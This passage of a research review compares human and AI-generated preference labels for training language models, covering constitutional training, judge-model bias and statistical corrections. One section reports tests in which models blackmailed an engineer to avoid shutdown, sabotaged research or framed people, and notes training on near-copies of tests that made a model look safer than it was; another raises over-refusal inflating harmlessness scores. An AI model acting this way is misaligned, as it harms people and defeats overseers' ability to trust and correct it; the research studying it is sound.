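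Anthropic explains that Claude uses the constitution to produce several kinds of training data, including material that teaches the constitution, conversations in which it might matter, responses that follow it, and rankings of possible responses. A model therefore both writes and labels the data. People wrote the constitution and decided which of its aims take priority when they conflict, after taking comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models. Anthropic treats the constitution as the final authority over the rest of Claude's training, but warns that the model does not always live up to it, and uses separate evaluations to find out where.

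As human labels for these behaviours have disappeared, the amount of human writing has grown. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says in these documents that it has stopped buying human labels. Lambert reports that synthetic data has largely replaced human-written answers in the first stage of training, but that people still create the benchmarks and the reference answers. The developers' accounts are good evidence of what a model can produce from a written specification, but much weaker evidence of what the companies no longer pay people to do.

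### Behaviour that training did not cover

The hardest published test of these methods concerns models that act as agents. In 2025 Anthropic placed models in fictional companies where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and some of them did. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to a gap in Claude 4's training. Nearly all of its safety data was ordinary chat without tool use, and what the model learned from it did not carry over to work as an agent.

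The researchers then tried several synthetic datasets on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime:

| Synthetic training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists temptations much like those in the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | 29 million | 3% |
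| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the 15% case, a judge model had checked that the AI behaved well in every example, so examples of correct behaviour taught surprisingly little on their own. To get the explanations, the researchers gave the model extra instructions about ethics and openness while it wrote, then removed those instructions before training.

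In the advice data, the user faced the temptation and the model had no tools, so the data was very different from the test. Claude wrote the dilemmas from sections of the constitution, drafted a reply to each, then reread the relevant section and rewrote the reply to match it. Without that rewrite the rate was 19%, so nearly all of the benefit came from Claude revising its own replies to match a text that people had written.

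Training on near-copies of the test also made the model look safer than it was. It reduced bad behaviour on the test but not in a broader automated audit, whereas the advice data reduced it in both. Anthropic saw the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on scenarios like those in the test. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training used the newer methods.

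Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, help to explain why reasons matter. They first trained two copies of a model on different synthetic documents, which explained an assistant's cheese preferences by a liking for affordable things in one case and for American things in the other. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant preferred cream cheese to Brie, among other things. The first copy then preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Examples of good behaviour are usually consistent with several motives, and an explanation can determine which one the model generalises from.

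The same method cut harmful actions by email agents from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training modelled on the first stage of deliberative alignment lowered the rates only to 48% and 14%. This qualifies OpenAI's report that deliberative alignment generalises strongly to new situations, though the comparison left out the reinforcement learning in OpenAI's full method. With far more training examples, the deliberative approach matched the first method on the second model, so the explanatory documents may mainly reduce the amount of data needed.

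Giving reasons also helped when Li and colleagues varied the specification itself. After training on rules alone, one model reinterpreted its safety policy to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. The rate fell to 12% when the researchers added more detailed rules, and to 2% when they instead explained the purpose of each rule.

Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvements from training on constitutional documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. They caution that Opus 4.5's score of 0% on the blackmail tests does not rule out harmful actions in untested situations. Neither team trained a comparison model on human labels for these agent scenarios, so nobody knows whether human labels would have worked better or worse.

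### What these behaviours have in common

One explanation for these successes is that the developer could describe the behaviour in words and the judge could recognise it. The evidence on recognition is good. Mu and colleagues tested judges of four sizes on their 518 hand-labelled responses, and accuracy rose from 44% for the smallest to 94% for the largest. At Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues got worse results when they selected training examples with the reward model from their ordinary RLHF than with a prompted judge, apparently because the reward model was poor at recognising good conduct by agents.

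Whether a behaviour can be trained without human labels depends more on how closely the judge model's judgements match the researchers' than on whether the behaviour can be stated. Anyone can write "produce a brilliant essay" in a constitution, but that doesn't mean the judge model can recognise one. The principles in Constitutional AI were hardly more precise, and using more of them did not raise the harmlessness scores. They worked because the model's judgements of harm were already close to the researchers'. When the judgements are further apart, a detailed policy helps by breaking the behaviour into parts that the model can check.

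The explanation also doesn't fully account for two of the recipes, which hardly needed a judge. Wei and colleagues built the right answer into the template, and Maiya and colleagues assumed that the answer written in character was the better one. In most of the recipes, the model could already behave as intended when told to. In deliberative alignment, character training and Anthropic's work on agents, the researchers put instructions in the prompt, collected the output, deleted the instructions and trained on what was left. The revisions in Constitutional AI work in much the same way. Training makes the model do by default what it previously did on request, and human labels add little if the model can already do it. This fits Young's argument that a constitution brings out knowledge that a model's ordinary writing does not show. It also fits the failure of Wei and colleagues' smallest model,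 which probably could not tell true claims from false ones.

This account is tentative, since developers are more likely to publish the methods that worked. If it is right, synthetic data will fall short where no available model can do the task well even with careful instructions, or where the judge cannot tell whether the model has done it well. In 2024, Mu and colleagues expected essay writing to be such a case. They suggested using rules for anything easy to check, such as a ban on slang, and human preference labels for qualities like the essay's overall coherence.

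## What happens when synthetic labels replace human ones in a direct comparison?

Most of the methods described so far were never compared with a model trained on human labels of comparable quality. In 2023 Lee and colleagues at Google made such a comparison. They took three collections of response pairs that people had already labelled: OpenAI's summaries of Reddit posts, and two sets of chat replies from Anthropic, one labelled for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They then had a large version of Google's PaLM 2 model label the same pairs. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the synthetic ones, and used each to train a very small PaLM 2. The prompts, candidate responses and number of labels stayed the same, so any difference in the results should come from the source of the labels.

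Three human raters ranked the finished models' responses to each prompt, except on harmlessness, where they marked each response as harmful or harmless.

| What raters judged | Human labels | Synthetic labels | Human, adjusted for length | Synthetic, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins over the starting model | 73% | 71% | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful chat: wins over the starting model | 64% | 63% | 61% | 61% |
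| Harmless chat: share of harmless replies | 76% | 88% | 78% | 91% |

When raters compared a model trained on synthetic labels directly with one trained on human labels, they chose the synthetic-label model 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful chat. Both kinds of training produced longer summaries (just over 160 characters, up from 132), which raters tend to prefer. Adjusting for length removes more than half of the improvement in summaries but leaves the two kinds of labels level.

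Training on synthetic labels produced a much higher harmlessness score than training on human labels. The starting model scored 64%. But a model that refused every request would score 100% on this test. Mu and colleagues later showed that needless refusals can be common, and without a count of them we can't tell whether the synthetic labels improved the model's judgement or only made it more cautious.

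The tie on helpfulness is odd, because the reward model trained on human labels was better at predicting new human labels (76.0% against 67.8%). When Lee and colleagues tried two prompts for the judge, the simpler prompt led to the more accurate reward model, but raters preferred the summaries produced with the other one 59% of the time. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that, among newer judges too, the most accurate one on a fixed test doesn't necessarily train the best model. So studies that only compare labels, such as Omar and colleagues' replacement test, can't settle whether human labels are replaceable, because that requires training models on the labels.

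The judge does not have to be better than the model it trains. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the small model scored its own answers during reinforcement learning, and raters preferred the trained model to the starting model 66% of the time on helpful chat. This fits the earlier suggestion that training often makes a model do by default what it can already recognise as good.

Lee and colleagues also trained a reward model for summaries on human and synthetic labels together. The model trained with this reward model beat the starting model 71% of the time, the same rate as with synthetic labels alone. G, the gain from adding human labels to synthetic ones, was therefore about zero. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from separate rating sessions, but it is one of the few based on human ratings.

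### The same swap with newer models

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) also changed only the labels, using GPT-4o to relabel OpenAI's summary pairs and Anthropic's chat pairs. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on each version with Direct Preference Optimization, then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare each trained model's answers with the starting model's.

| Source of labels | Wins on chat | Wins on summaries |
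|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| People, as collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| People, after automatic correction | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The last row shows what the paper calls human labels. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the human labels, then reversed every label that conflicted with the reward model's scores, without anyone rechecking the pairs. This changed 25% of the labels on chat and 20% on summaries. On chat, human labels beat GPT-4o's by 6.5 points after this change but by only 1.8 points before it, and with about 4,000 test prompts a 1.8-point gap could be chance.

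A reward model that pools 161,000 chat labels can average out random errors and then correct individual labels, but it should not be able to correct systematic errors. Xu and colleagues tried a similar correction on labels from GPT-4o mini, retraining a reward model for five rounds on the labels it was most confident about, without human help. Its accuracy on chat rose from 75.0% to 75.7%. This supports Lambert's rule that human data is noisy and synthetic data is biased, although accuracy was measured against the corrected human labels, which favours the human side.

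### Equal budgets instead of equal numbers

Synthetic labels are so much cheaper than human ones that few developers have to choose between equal numbers of each. In November 2026 Banerjee and colleagues compared the two sources at equal cost. They trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) on $100 to $1,000 of data from each source, and added a $13,000 tier for human data only. They priced a human example at $1.30, a synthetic chat at about one cent and a synthetic summary at about two cents.

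| Budget | Human examples | Synthetic chats | Synthetic summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 52,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

The human data came mainly from HelpSteer3 for chat, where annotators compared assistant responses under explicit guidelines, and from the same OpenAI collection that Lee and colleagues had used for summaries. To make the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model generated conversations and Reddit-style posts in the voice of randomly chosen personas, then wrote two candidate responses for each. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model chose between them by majority vote. Each model was first trained to imitate the preferred responses, then trained with Direct Preference Optimization. Finally, gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, compared each trained model's answers to 2,048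 test prompts with reference answers from the human datasets.

Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending on chat and the first $100 on summaries, after which performance levelled off or fell. Olmo's win rate on chat dropped from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 tier, while the share of its responses that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues think that extra examples from one small generator and one judge add less and less new information, and that continued training on them can eventually make the model worse.

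Models trained on HelpSteer3 stayed close to their untrained level at every budget up to $1,000. At $13,000 they passed the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. On summaries the human data never caught up. Llama reached 59% with $13,000 of human data, against 72% at its best with synthetic data. Qwen, which could already summarise fairly well, got worse before it got better:

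| Human summary examples | Cost | Qwen's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

Even the last figure is well below what Qwen reached with a few hundred dollars of synthetic data.

The result at low budgets is solid, but we can learn little about human judgement from it because 76 examples are too few to teach a model much, whoever labels them. The chat result at $13,000 is more informative. On two of the three models, 10,000 human examples beat the best result from any tested amount of synthetic data. The synthetic data could have a systematic fault that the human labels lack, but HelpSteer3 also contains different responses, which could explain the difference too.

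The dollar figures depend on the price of a human example. The curves kept their shape when Banerjee and colleagues varied that price from $1.00 to $1.60, but HelpSteer3 examples may well cost more because annotators have to read over 1,000 tokens on average, nearly six times the length of examples in Anthropic's chat data. At $10 a label, within the range Lambert gives, the 10,000 examples would cost $100,000.

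### Text and labels are different things

On OpenAI's summary pairs, human and synthetic labels tied in experiments by Lee and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, but Banerjee and colleagues found that synthetic data worked far better than the same human data. The results probably differ because the first two experiments kept the summaries and replaced the labels, whereas Banerjee and colleagues replaced the posts, summaries and labels together. The summaries in the human data date from 2020 or earlier, and training began by imitating the preferred ones. A model that imitates those summaries will probably write worse ones than a model that imitates a much newer system, even if the human labels are perfect. People could also label modern summaries, but this experiment can't show how well that would work.

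The same confusion affects the result on mixing human and synthetic data. Banerjee and colleagues divided $13,000 between the two, spending 95% to 99% of it on human data. Synthetic examples are so cheap that a 95/5 split on chat still buys about 9,500 human examples and 64,000 synthetic ones, and a 99/1 split buys about 9,900 and 12,700. The mixtures nearly always did worse than the better source alone. With Llama on summaries, every mixture scored between 52% and 56%, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone.

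Taken at face value, G is negative here, which means that adding the human data made the model worse. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that mixing dilutes the better source. But if the human labels were the problem, combining labels should also have hurt in Lee and colleagues' experiment, where both kinds of label applied to the same collection of summaries, and it made no significant difference there. The more likely problem is that training on the mixtures made the model imitate two quite different kinds of text. Neither team tried adding human labels in a later stage of training, or using them to correct the judge as Xia and colleagues propose.

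Training on one human source, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), left models in all three families below their untrained level. SHP infers preferences from Reddit scores, counting one comment as better than another if it was posted later but still scored higher. Banerjee and colleagues tried keeping only four question-and-answer forums, one pair per post, and pairs where one score was more than double the other, but the gap remained. They conclude that the problem is probably the votes, which also depend on humour, visibility and how well a comment fits in with the community.

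SHP's failure may be due as much to the Reddit comments as to the votes used to label them. Lee and colleagues had also tried SHP, and neither the votes nor synthetic labels produced a meaningful improvement once they adjusted for length. An upvote on another person's comment is also not a human label in the sense used here. SHP's failure is therefore very weak evidence against paying people to label, though it is a good reason to check where a "human" dataset comes from.

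### When a judge model marks the exam

A judge model scored every result in the fixed-budget study. This can favour synthetic data if the judge has similar preferences to the model that wrote or labelled the data, because models trained on that data will have learned those preferences.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a judge model favours its own student, a model trained on its responses. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each wrote responses to the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a small model on each set. The same three models then judged the students against one another. For each pair of judges, the researchers calculated how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate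 and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's rate is 10 points higher, an excess of 20%. The leakage score is the mean of the two judges' excesses.

| Link between judge and training data (GPT-4o and Gemini) | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the responses | 23.6% |
| A close relative of the judge wrote them | 8.9% |
| A more distant model from the same family wrote them | 2.8% |
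| The judge only labelled preferences | 5.2% |

The effect is not universal, since the score between GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero. The judges were little better than chance at recognising their own students' responses. They seem to have responded to style and layout instead. In a follow-up test, rewriting the responses to remove their style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

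Banerjee and colleagues avoided the worst of this by using models from different developers to write, label and score. But judges from different families share many of their errors, as Kohli found with a panel of nine. On summaries, the instructions for the labelling and scoring judges also overlapped. Both prompts listed coverage, accuracy and coherence as criteria and gave little or no weight to polish or the poster's tone, although the scoring prompt put conciseness and correct format first. Training on the synthetic labels therefore partly trained the model to meet the scoring judge's criteria, whereas the people who labelled OpenAI's collection had never seen the wording of these prompts.

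The study's check on its judge could not have detected such a bias. Two of the paper's authors each labelled 50 comparisons per task, following the judge's instructions. On chat, they agreed with each other 80% of the time and with the judge 72% and 76% of the time. On summaries, they agreed with each other 60% of the time and with the judge 78% and 66%. The judge therefore agreed with each author about as often as the authors agreed with each other, but with 50 comparisons per task, these figures have a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way. A second judge agreed with the first on 84% of chats and 66% of summaries, but it came from the same Qwen family as the labelling model.

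A judge can agree with people very often and still be seriously biased. Suppose that in 100 comparisons between two models, people prefer each model 50 times. In 80 of these comparisons, the judge makes the same choices as people, and each model wins 40. In the other 20, the responses are close, and the judge always picks the model trained on synthetic labels because of its layout. People would pick that model in ten of those 20, so the judge agrees with people 90% of the time overall, but its result is a 60–40 win instead of a tie.

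Model judges and people do disagree in practice, though the clearest example does not compare sources of training labels. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, while a Qwen judge rated them far below GPT-5.2's.

Lee and colleagues' 2023 experiment is still the only one of these direct comparisons that people scored, but a judge model helped choose which version of each trained model the raters saw. *RSI Arena* (2026) collected human votes on chat models that AI systems had trained and on NVIDIA's Instruct model. NVIDIA's model led at first, but it was level with the best of the others once the researchers adjusted for style. These models differed in far more than their labels, so the result is weak evidence about label sources, but it does show that human votes depend on presentation too.

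A team that can't afford to have people score everything can have them label a random sample, then use those labels to correct the judge's scores. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) explains that this works even if nobody knows the judge's bias, as long as the human labels are good. None of the judge-scored comparisons of label sources did this.

Synthetic data's early lead in the fixed-budget comparison would almost certainly remain under human scoring, because at those prices the human-trained models had hardly improved. A preference for longer answers can't explain the chat results, because models trained on synthetic chats averaged 82 tokens per response and those trained on HelpSteer3 averaged 288. The comparisons between each source's best result are much less reliable. Llama's 13-point gap on summaries is not much bigger than the bias in the example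 above, and the scoring prompt for summaries explicitly favoured short ones.

### Small generators and easy tasks

The fixed-budget study may also underrate synthetic data, so HelpSteer3's win over it on two models could easily be temporary. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote all the synthetic data, and Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger one might raise the ceiling on performance. Writing the chats cost about $16 and judging them about $1,053, so a generator ten times as expensive would have added only 13% to the total.

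The tasks in all three comparisons could also hide the benefit of better labels. General-purpose models already handle everyday chat and summaries of Reddit posts well, and the reference answers for chat in the fixed-budget study were replies that crowdworkers had preferred in 2022. When a model already beats those replies 88% of the time, there is little room to measure whether better labels would have improved it further. Lambert observes that the claim that AI feedback can fully replace human data comes largely from chat tasks. On broader tests that include reasoning, later work got the best results by having people label the hardest cases and a model label the rest.

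## How much does a small amount of human data add?

Most of the direct comparisons used human labels as additional training examples, although synthetic examples cost about a hundredth as much. A developer who can afford only a few thousand human labels can use them in ways that let each one affect many synthetic labels. They can start a pipeline that then generates its own data, check existing data, or measure a judge's systematic error so that training can correct for it.

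### Starting a synthetic pipeline

*ALMA* (Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues, 2024) started with the base version of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which had learned only to predict text. It used 9,000 labelled examples: 5,000 prompts and responses from an open dataset, and 4,000 ratings from 0 to 10 that people gave to model responses. Meta had used millions of human annotations to turn its Llama 3 models into the aligned Instruct versions.

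The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the base model on the responses and another on the ratings, to act as a judge. They also had the base model write 100 million new prompts modelled on the seed prompts. In each of ten rounds, the newest model and two early copies together wrote 200 answers to each of 50,000 prompts, and the judge picked the best answer to each prompt. At the end of each round, the researchers retrained the base model on the original responses and all the answers picked so far.

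GPT-4o scored the models on five sets of test prompts. The base model averaged 4.00 with three worked examples in its prompt, and training on the 5,000 seed responses alone raised the average to 7.94. Ten rounds of synthetic data then raised it to 8.22, compared with 8.25 for Llama 3 Instruct. The seed responses therefore closed 93% of the gap between the base model and Llama 3 Instruct. Much of that gain probably came from learning to answer requests at all, which a few thousand examples can teach.

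It is hard to tell how much the human ratings contributed. On RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known winners, the base model picked the winner 49% of the time. Fine-tuning on the 4,000 ratings raised this to 67%. The researchers then replaced the judge's whole-number rating with a probability-weighted average, as Lee and colleagues had done, and accuracy rose to 85%. This added as much as the ratings had, without any new labels. Nobody tested the weighted average without the human ratings. On the hardest chat comparisons, the final judge was right only 54% of the time.

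ALMA (Yasunaga et al.) shows that 9,000 labelled examples can be enough for general chat, at least when models do the scoring. It does not test other numbers of labelled examples, and it leaves safety to later work.

Newer methods use a few preference labels to label a larger set of pairs. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) trains a classifier on a small human-labelled set, then uses it to label the remaining pairs when it is confident enough. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Four annotators compared models trained on the probe's labels with models trained on 50,000 original labels from Anthropic's chat data. The models trained on the probe's labels won under one training loss (Identity Preference Optimization) but lost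 under another (Direct Preference Optimization), which was more sensitive to wrong labels. Whether a small human-labelled set is enough therefore depends partly on the training method.

### Removing the last human examples

*A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024) gradually replaced human training examples with synthetic ones in eight datasets for fact-checking and for answering questions about a text. The paper used GPT-3.5 to write synthetic examples from the same source texts, then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on mixtures of constant size. Replacing up to 90% of the human examples usually did little harm to performance, but replacing the last 10% caused a sharp drop. With 5,000 training examples in total, a model did reliably better when 125 of them were human than when all were synthetic.

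They also estimated an exchange rate. They trained models on synthetic sets of different sizes and fitted the curve

score = a₀ + a₁ ln(number of synthetic examples)

The study then added 200 human examples to a synthetic set, measured the new score, and used the curve to estimate how many synthetic examples would have produced the same score.

| Dataset | Extra synthetic examples needed to match 200 human ones (median) | Per human example |
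|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 237 | 1 |
| ROPES | 6,006 | 30 |
| WANLI | 16,905 | 85 |
| FairyTaleQA | 36,901 | 185 |

If a human example costs a hundred times as much as a synthetic one, it is worth buying for FairyTaleQA, close to break-even for WANLI and a waste of money for FEVER. The larger estimates are very uncertain, because when more synthetic data barely raises the score, matching even a tiny gain takes an enormous number of synthetic examples. The mean estimate for FairyTaleQA was 281,951 synthetic examples, almost eight times the median. Ashok and May advise against taking such numbers literally, and read them as a sign that human data may complement synthetic data by allowing a level of performance that synthetic data alone never reaches.

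The human examples may have helped because the tests were human-written too. To check this, Ashok and May trained models on some fact-checking datasets and tested them on others, and more synthetic data still led to worse results. The same pattern appeared when GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the examples. In the human data, people had written the claims and questions as well as the labels, and the synthetic claims and questions had more wording copied from the source texts. The benefit may therefore come from human writing rather than human judgement. Fact-checking is also not an alignment behaviour, and all these models date from 2024 or earlier.

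A more recent study of text classification in several languages, *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026), found no such advantage for very small amounts of human data. Human and synthetic examples worked about equally well up to roughly 100 of each. Beyond that, the gains from synthetic examples began to level off, while human examples kept improving the model. At 400 examples, results with human data were up to 5% better in widely used languages and up to 10% better in languages with less available text. The model that generated the examples is probably weaker in those languages, so better models may narrow the gap.

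### Checking labels that already exist

Most public preference data is synthetic and of uneven quality. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and used a small number of human judgements to decide which labels to trust.

In the first stage, models described each pair's task type, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good answer would contain, and how to judge it. Annotators used these descriptions to check a small set of pairs, which gave the gold labels. The researchers trained a reward model on labels from judge models and tested it against the gold labels. For each gold pair the reward model got wrong, they took eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool, and for each pair it got right, they took fewer. Judge models then labelled these new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs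 in their prompts as examples. The researchers ran this cycle eight times.

The second stage involved no people. The researchers trained another reward model on the gold labels alone. One of their filters kept a pair only if its original label agreed with that model and with either the judges or the best reward model from the first stage. In all, 26 million pairs remained after curation. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on them averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8.

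Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 judgements a week for about nine months, roughly 100,000 in total. Each judgement cost $0.10 to $0.70.

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the pipeline separately in its first round:

| Change | Gain in the reward model's average score | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone curate new pairs | 0.1 | No curation |
| People curate new pairs | 2.3 | Starting reward model |
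| Judges see similar human-labelled pairs | 0.9 | Plain model annotation |
| People see only the conversation and the two responses | 0.4 | Starting reward model |
| People also see the models' descriptions | 1.1 | Starting reward model |
| People follow the full protocol, with search and AI assistance | 3.2 | Starting reward model |

The last three rows come from a separate experiment, in which the same annotators worked on three different subsets of the data. Reward models trained on those subsets before curation already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gains of 0.4 from unaided human labels and 0.1 from models alone could be due to chance. Only people with good instructions and AI tools clearly improved the data.

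### What counts as a human label?

The annotators could use search engines and most of the leading models of the time. They had to search the web to check facts and have a model run any code. For many objective questions, models marked the answers correct or incorrect in bulk before an annotator looked at them. Because the annotators were responsible for the final verdict, Liu and colleagues call the result human annotation, and it fits this report's definition of a human label.

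But the 3.2-point gain does not measure what the person added. That would require a comparison in which judge models had the same tools and instructions and nobody checked their verdicts. Liu and colleagues did not run one, though they did measure how often different labelling methods agreed with the gold labels:

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
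| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt | 93% | 84% |

This test favours the combined methods, because people made the gold labels with AI tools. Even so, the gap between unaided people and models alone is 6 points on objective pairs and 13 on subjective ones. Liu and colleagues found models with tools faster and more reliable than their annotators at maths and code, so people probably contributed most where there was nothing to look up. The descriptions may hide some of that contribution, because they set out what annotators should value, much as a human-written rubric would. The researchers acknowledge that this may have suppressed minority preferences.

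AI assistance also makes human and synthetic labels harder to compare. If annotators accept GPT-4o's account of the facts, their labels will repeat some of its mistakes. A study comparing these labels with GPT-4o's own will then find more agreement than it would have found with labels from unaided annotators. Datasets should therefore record which tools the annotators used.

Liu and colleagues did not get satisfactory results from fully automatic curation, but they could not afford to run the strongest reasoning models at scale. Newer results are more encouraging. *PADMÉ* (2026) builds synthetic preference pairs for testing models that evaluate AI agents, then passes them through a series of filters. Filtering raised the labels' agreement with the majority of three annotators from 73.3% to 84.6%. The annotators also agreed with one another more on the remaining pairs, so part of the gain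 came from dropping ambiguous cases. Dropping them is a sensible way to clean a test set, but a model trained only on clear cases may not learn the fine distinctions that human labels were meant to provide.

### Correcting a judge's systematic error

Checking removes or reverses individual labels, whereas the correction that Xia and colleagues propose changes the training loss. To derive it, let ℓ_J be the loss on a pair under the judge's label and ℓ_H the loss on the same pair under a human label. The developer wants to minimise the average of ℓ_H but has few human labels. For any pair,

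ℓ_H = ℓ_J − (ℓ_J − ℓ_H)

The same is true of averages, and the two terms on the right can come from different samples. The judge can label a large number of pairs, N, which gives the average of ℓ_J. The term in brackets is the judge's bias, and estimating it requires a smaller number of pairs, n, that both the judge and people have labelled. The corrected loss is therefore

L = (1/N) Σ ℓ_J − (1/n) Σ (ℓ_J − ℓ_H)

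where the first sum runs over the large set and the second over the shared one.

In the case described earlier, the judge prefers the longer reply in 80% of pairs and people prefer it in 60%. Suppose the large set has 10,000 pairs and the shared set has 100, and let d be the model's score for the longer reply minus its score for the shorter one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a label favouring the longer reply has a loss of −ln σ(d), where σ is the logistic function. A label favouring the shorter reply has a loss of −ln σ(d) + d.

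- The judge's average loss, on either set, is −ln σ(d) + 0.2d.
- The human average loss on the shared pairs is −ln σ(d) + 0.4d.
- The estimated bias is the difference, −0.2d.
- Subtracting it from the judge's loss gives −ln σ(d) + 0.4d.

This is lowest at d = 0.41, where the model predicts that the longer reply wins 60% of the time, which matches people's preferences. Without the correction, the model would predict 80%. If the developer instead added the 100 human labels to the 10,000 synthetic ones, the model would predict 79.8%.

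Statisticians call the general method prediction-powered inference. It combines a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one to make an estimate more precise (*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, 2026). Xia and colleagues trace the idea to survey sampling in the 1970s.

### How far the correction can go

The correction removes the judge's bias on average, but the estimate of that bias is noisy because it is based on few human labels. In the example, the human preference rate has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points if the developer uses only the 100 human labels. If the judge and the people disagree on 20 of the 100 pairs, always in the same direction, the corrected rate has a standard error of 4.0 points. If they instead disagree on 40 pairs, 30 in one direction and 10 in the other, the bias is still 20 points but the standard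 error is 6.0, so the developer would get a more precise estimate from the human labels alone.

A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge's contribution an adjustable weight. With the best weight, the standard error is 3.9 points in the first case and just under 4.9 in the second. Even in the better case, 100 human labels give only as much precision as about 160 would alone, however many synthetic labels the developer adds. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that every unbiased correction of this kind has such a limit unless the judge's errors are perfectly predictable.

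Their own method accepts a little bias in exchange for less noise. It gives the human correction the weight

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the judge's bias and S/n is the smallest variance that an unbiased correction can reach. With a bias of 20 points and a standard error of 3.9, the weight is 0.96. With a bias of only 2 points it would be 0.21, so the developer should mostly trust the judge. In practice nobody knows B in advance, and 100 human labels can't distinguish a bias of 2 points from none. Frankel and colleagues estimate it repeatedly during training. They report better results than earlier corrections when human labels are scarce, but their largest preference experiment used UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI feedback.

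Xia and colleagues' experiments also lacked people for the most part. For summaries, the trusted labels came from Claude Haiku 5.5. The biased judge was a small Qwen model that the researchers had altered to favour longer summaries, and it agreed with Haiku on 63% of pairs. Haiku then compared the trained models' summaries with reference summaries:

| Share of pairs with trusted labels | Win rate, labels mixed together | Win rate, trusted labels used as a correction |
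|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.1% | 69.5% |
| 10% | 67.9% | 73.4% |
| 20% | 71.8% | 74.6% |
| 30% | 72.5% | 76.3% |
| 100% | 81.6% | – |

With the correction, trusted labels on 10% of pairs did about as well as trusted labels on 30% without it. At a 20% share, the correction still closed less than a third of the gap to full trusted labelling. Haiku both supplied the labels and scored the results, which may exaggerate the benefit. When a GPT model did the scoring, the gain at 20% fell from 2.8 points to 2.2, and the gain at 5% almost vanished. The experiment is good evidence that the method can bring a biased judge closer to a better one, but it does not show that a few labels can capture what people want. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) applies a similar correction to image generators. Its results were competitive with training entirely on human labels, and the gains were largest where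 the synthetic labels differed most from human preferences.

The correction can fail for reasons other than noise. It treats the human labels as the truth, so it would have reproduced the evasiveness that Anthropic's early crowdworkers rewarded. It also misses errors that don't appear in the shared pairs. If the judge is wrong only on medical questions, and these make up 1% of the data, 100 shared pairs will include about one medical question. When the responses in the shared pairs differ from those in the large set, Xia and colleagues give more weight to the pairs that resemble the large set, but weighting can't help with a kind of response that never appears in the shared pairs.

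The choice of pairs to label also matters, because most prediction-powered methods assume that it does not depend on the preferences already collected. Skywork's pipeline, however, looked for pairs like those its reward model had got wrong. If a judge is wrong on 5% of all pairs but on 40% of the pairs that such a search finds, subtracting the error measured on those pairs from the whole dataset would overcorrect badly. A developer can therefore use labels collected for checking to make corrections only if they know how likely each pair was to be chosen and adjust for it.

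### Why mixing can still fail

These gains seem to conflict with Banerjee and colleagues' finding that splitting a budget between human and synthetic data usually did worse than spending it all on the better source. But in their mixtures, each human example was only one among thousands. In the worked example above, 100 human labels moved the model's prediction by 20 points when used as a correction and by 0.2 when mixed in. Skywork likewise used its roughly 100,000 judgements to help decide which of 40 million pairs to keep.

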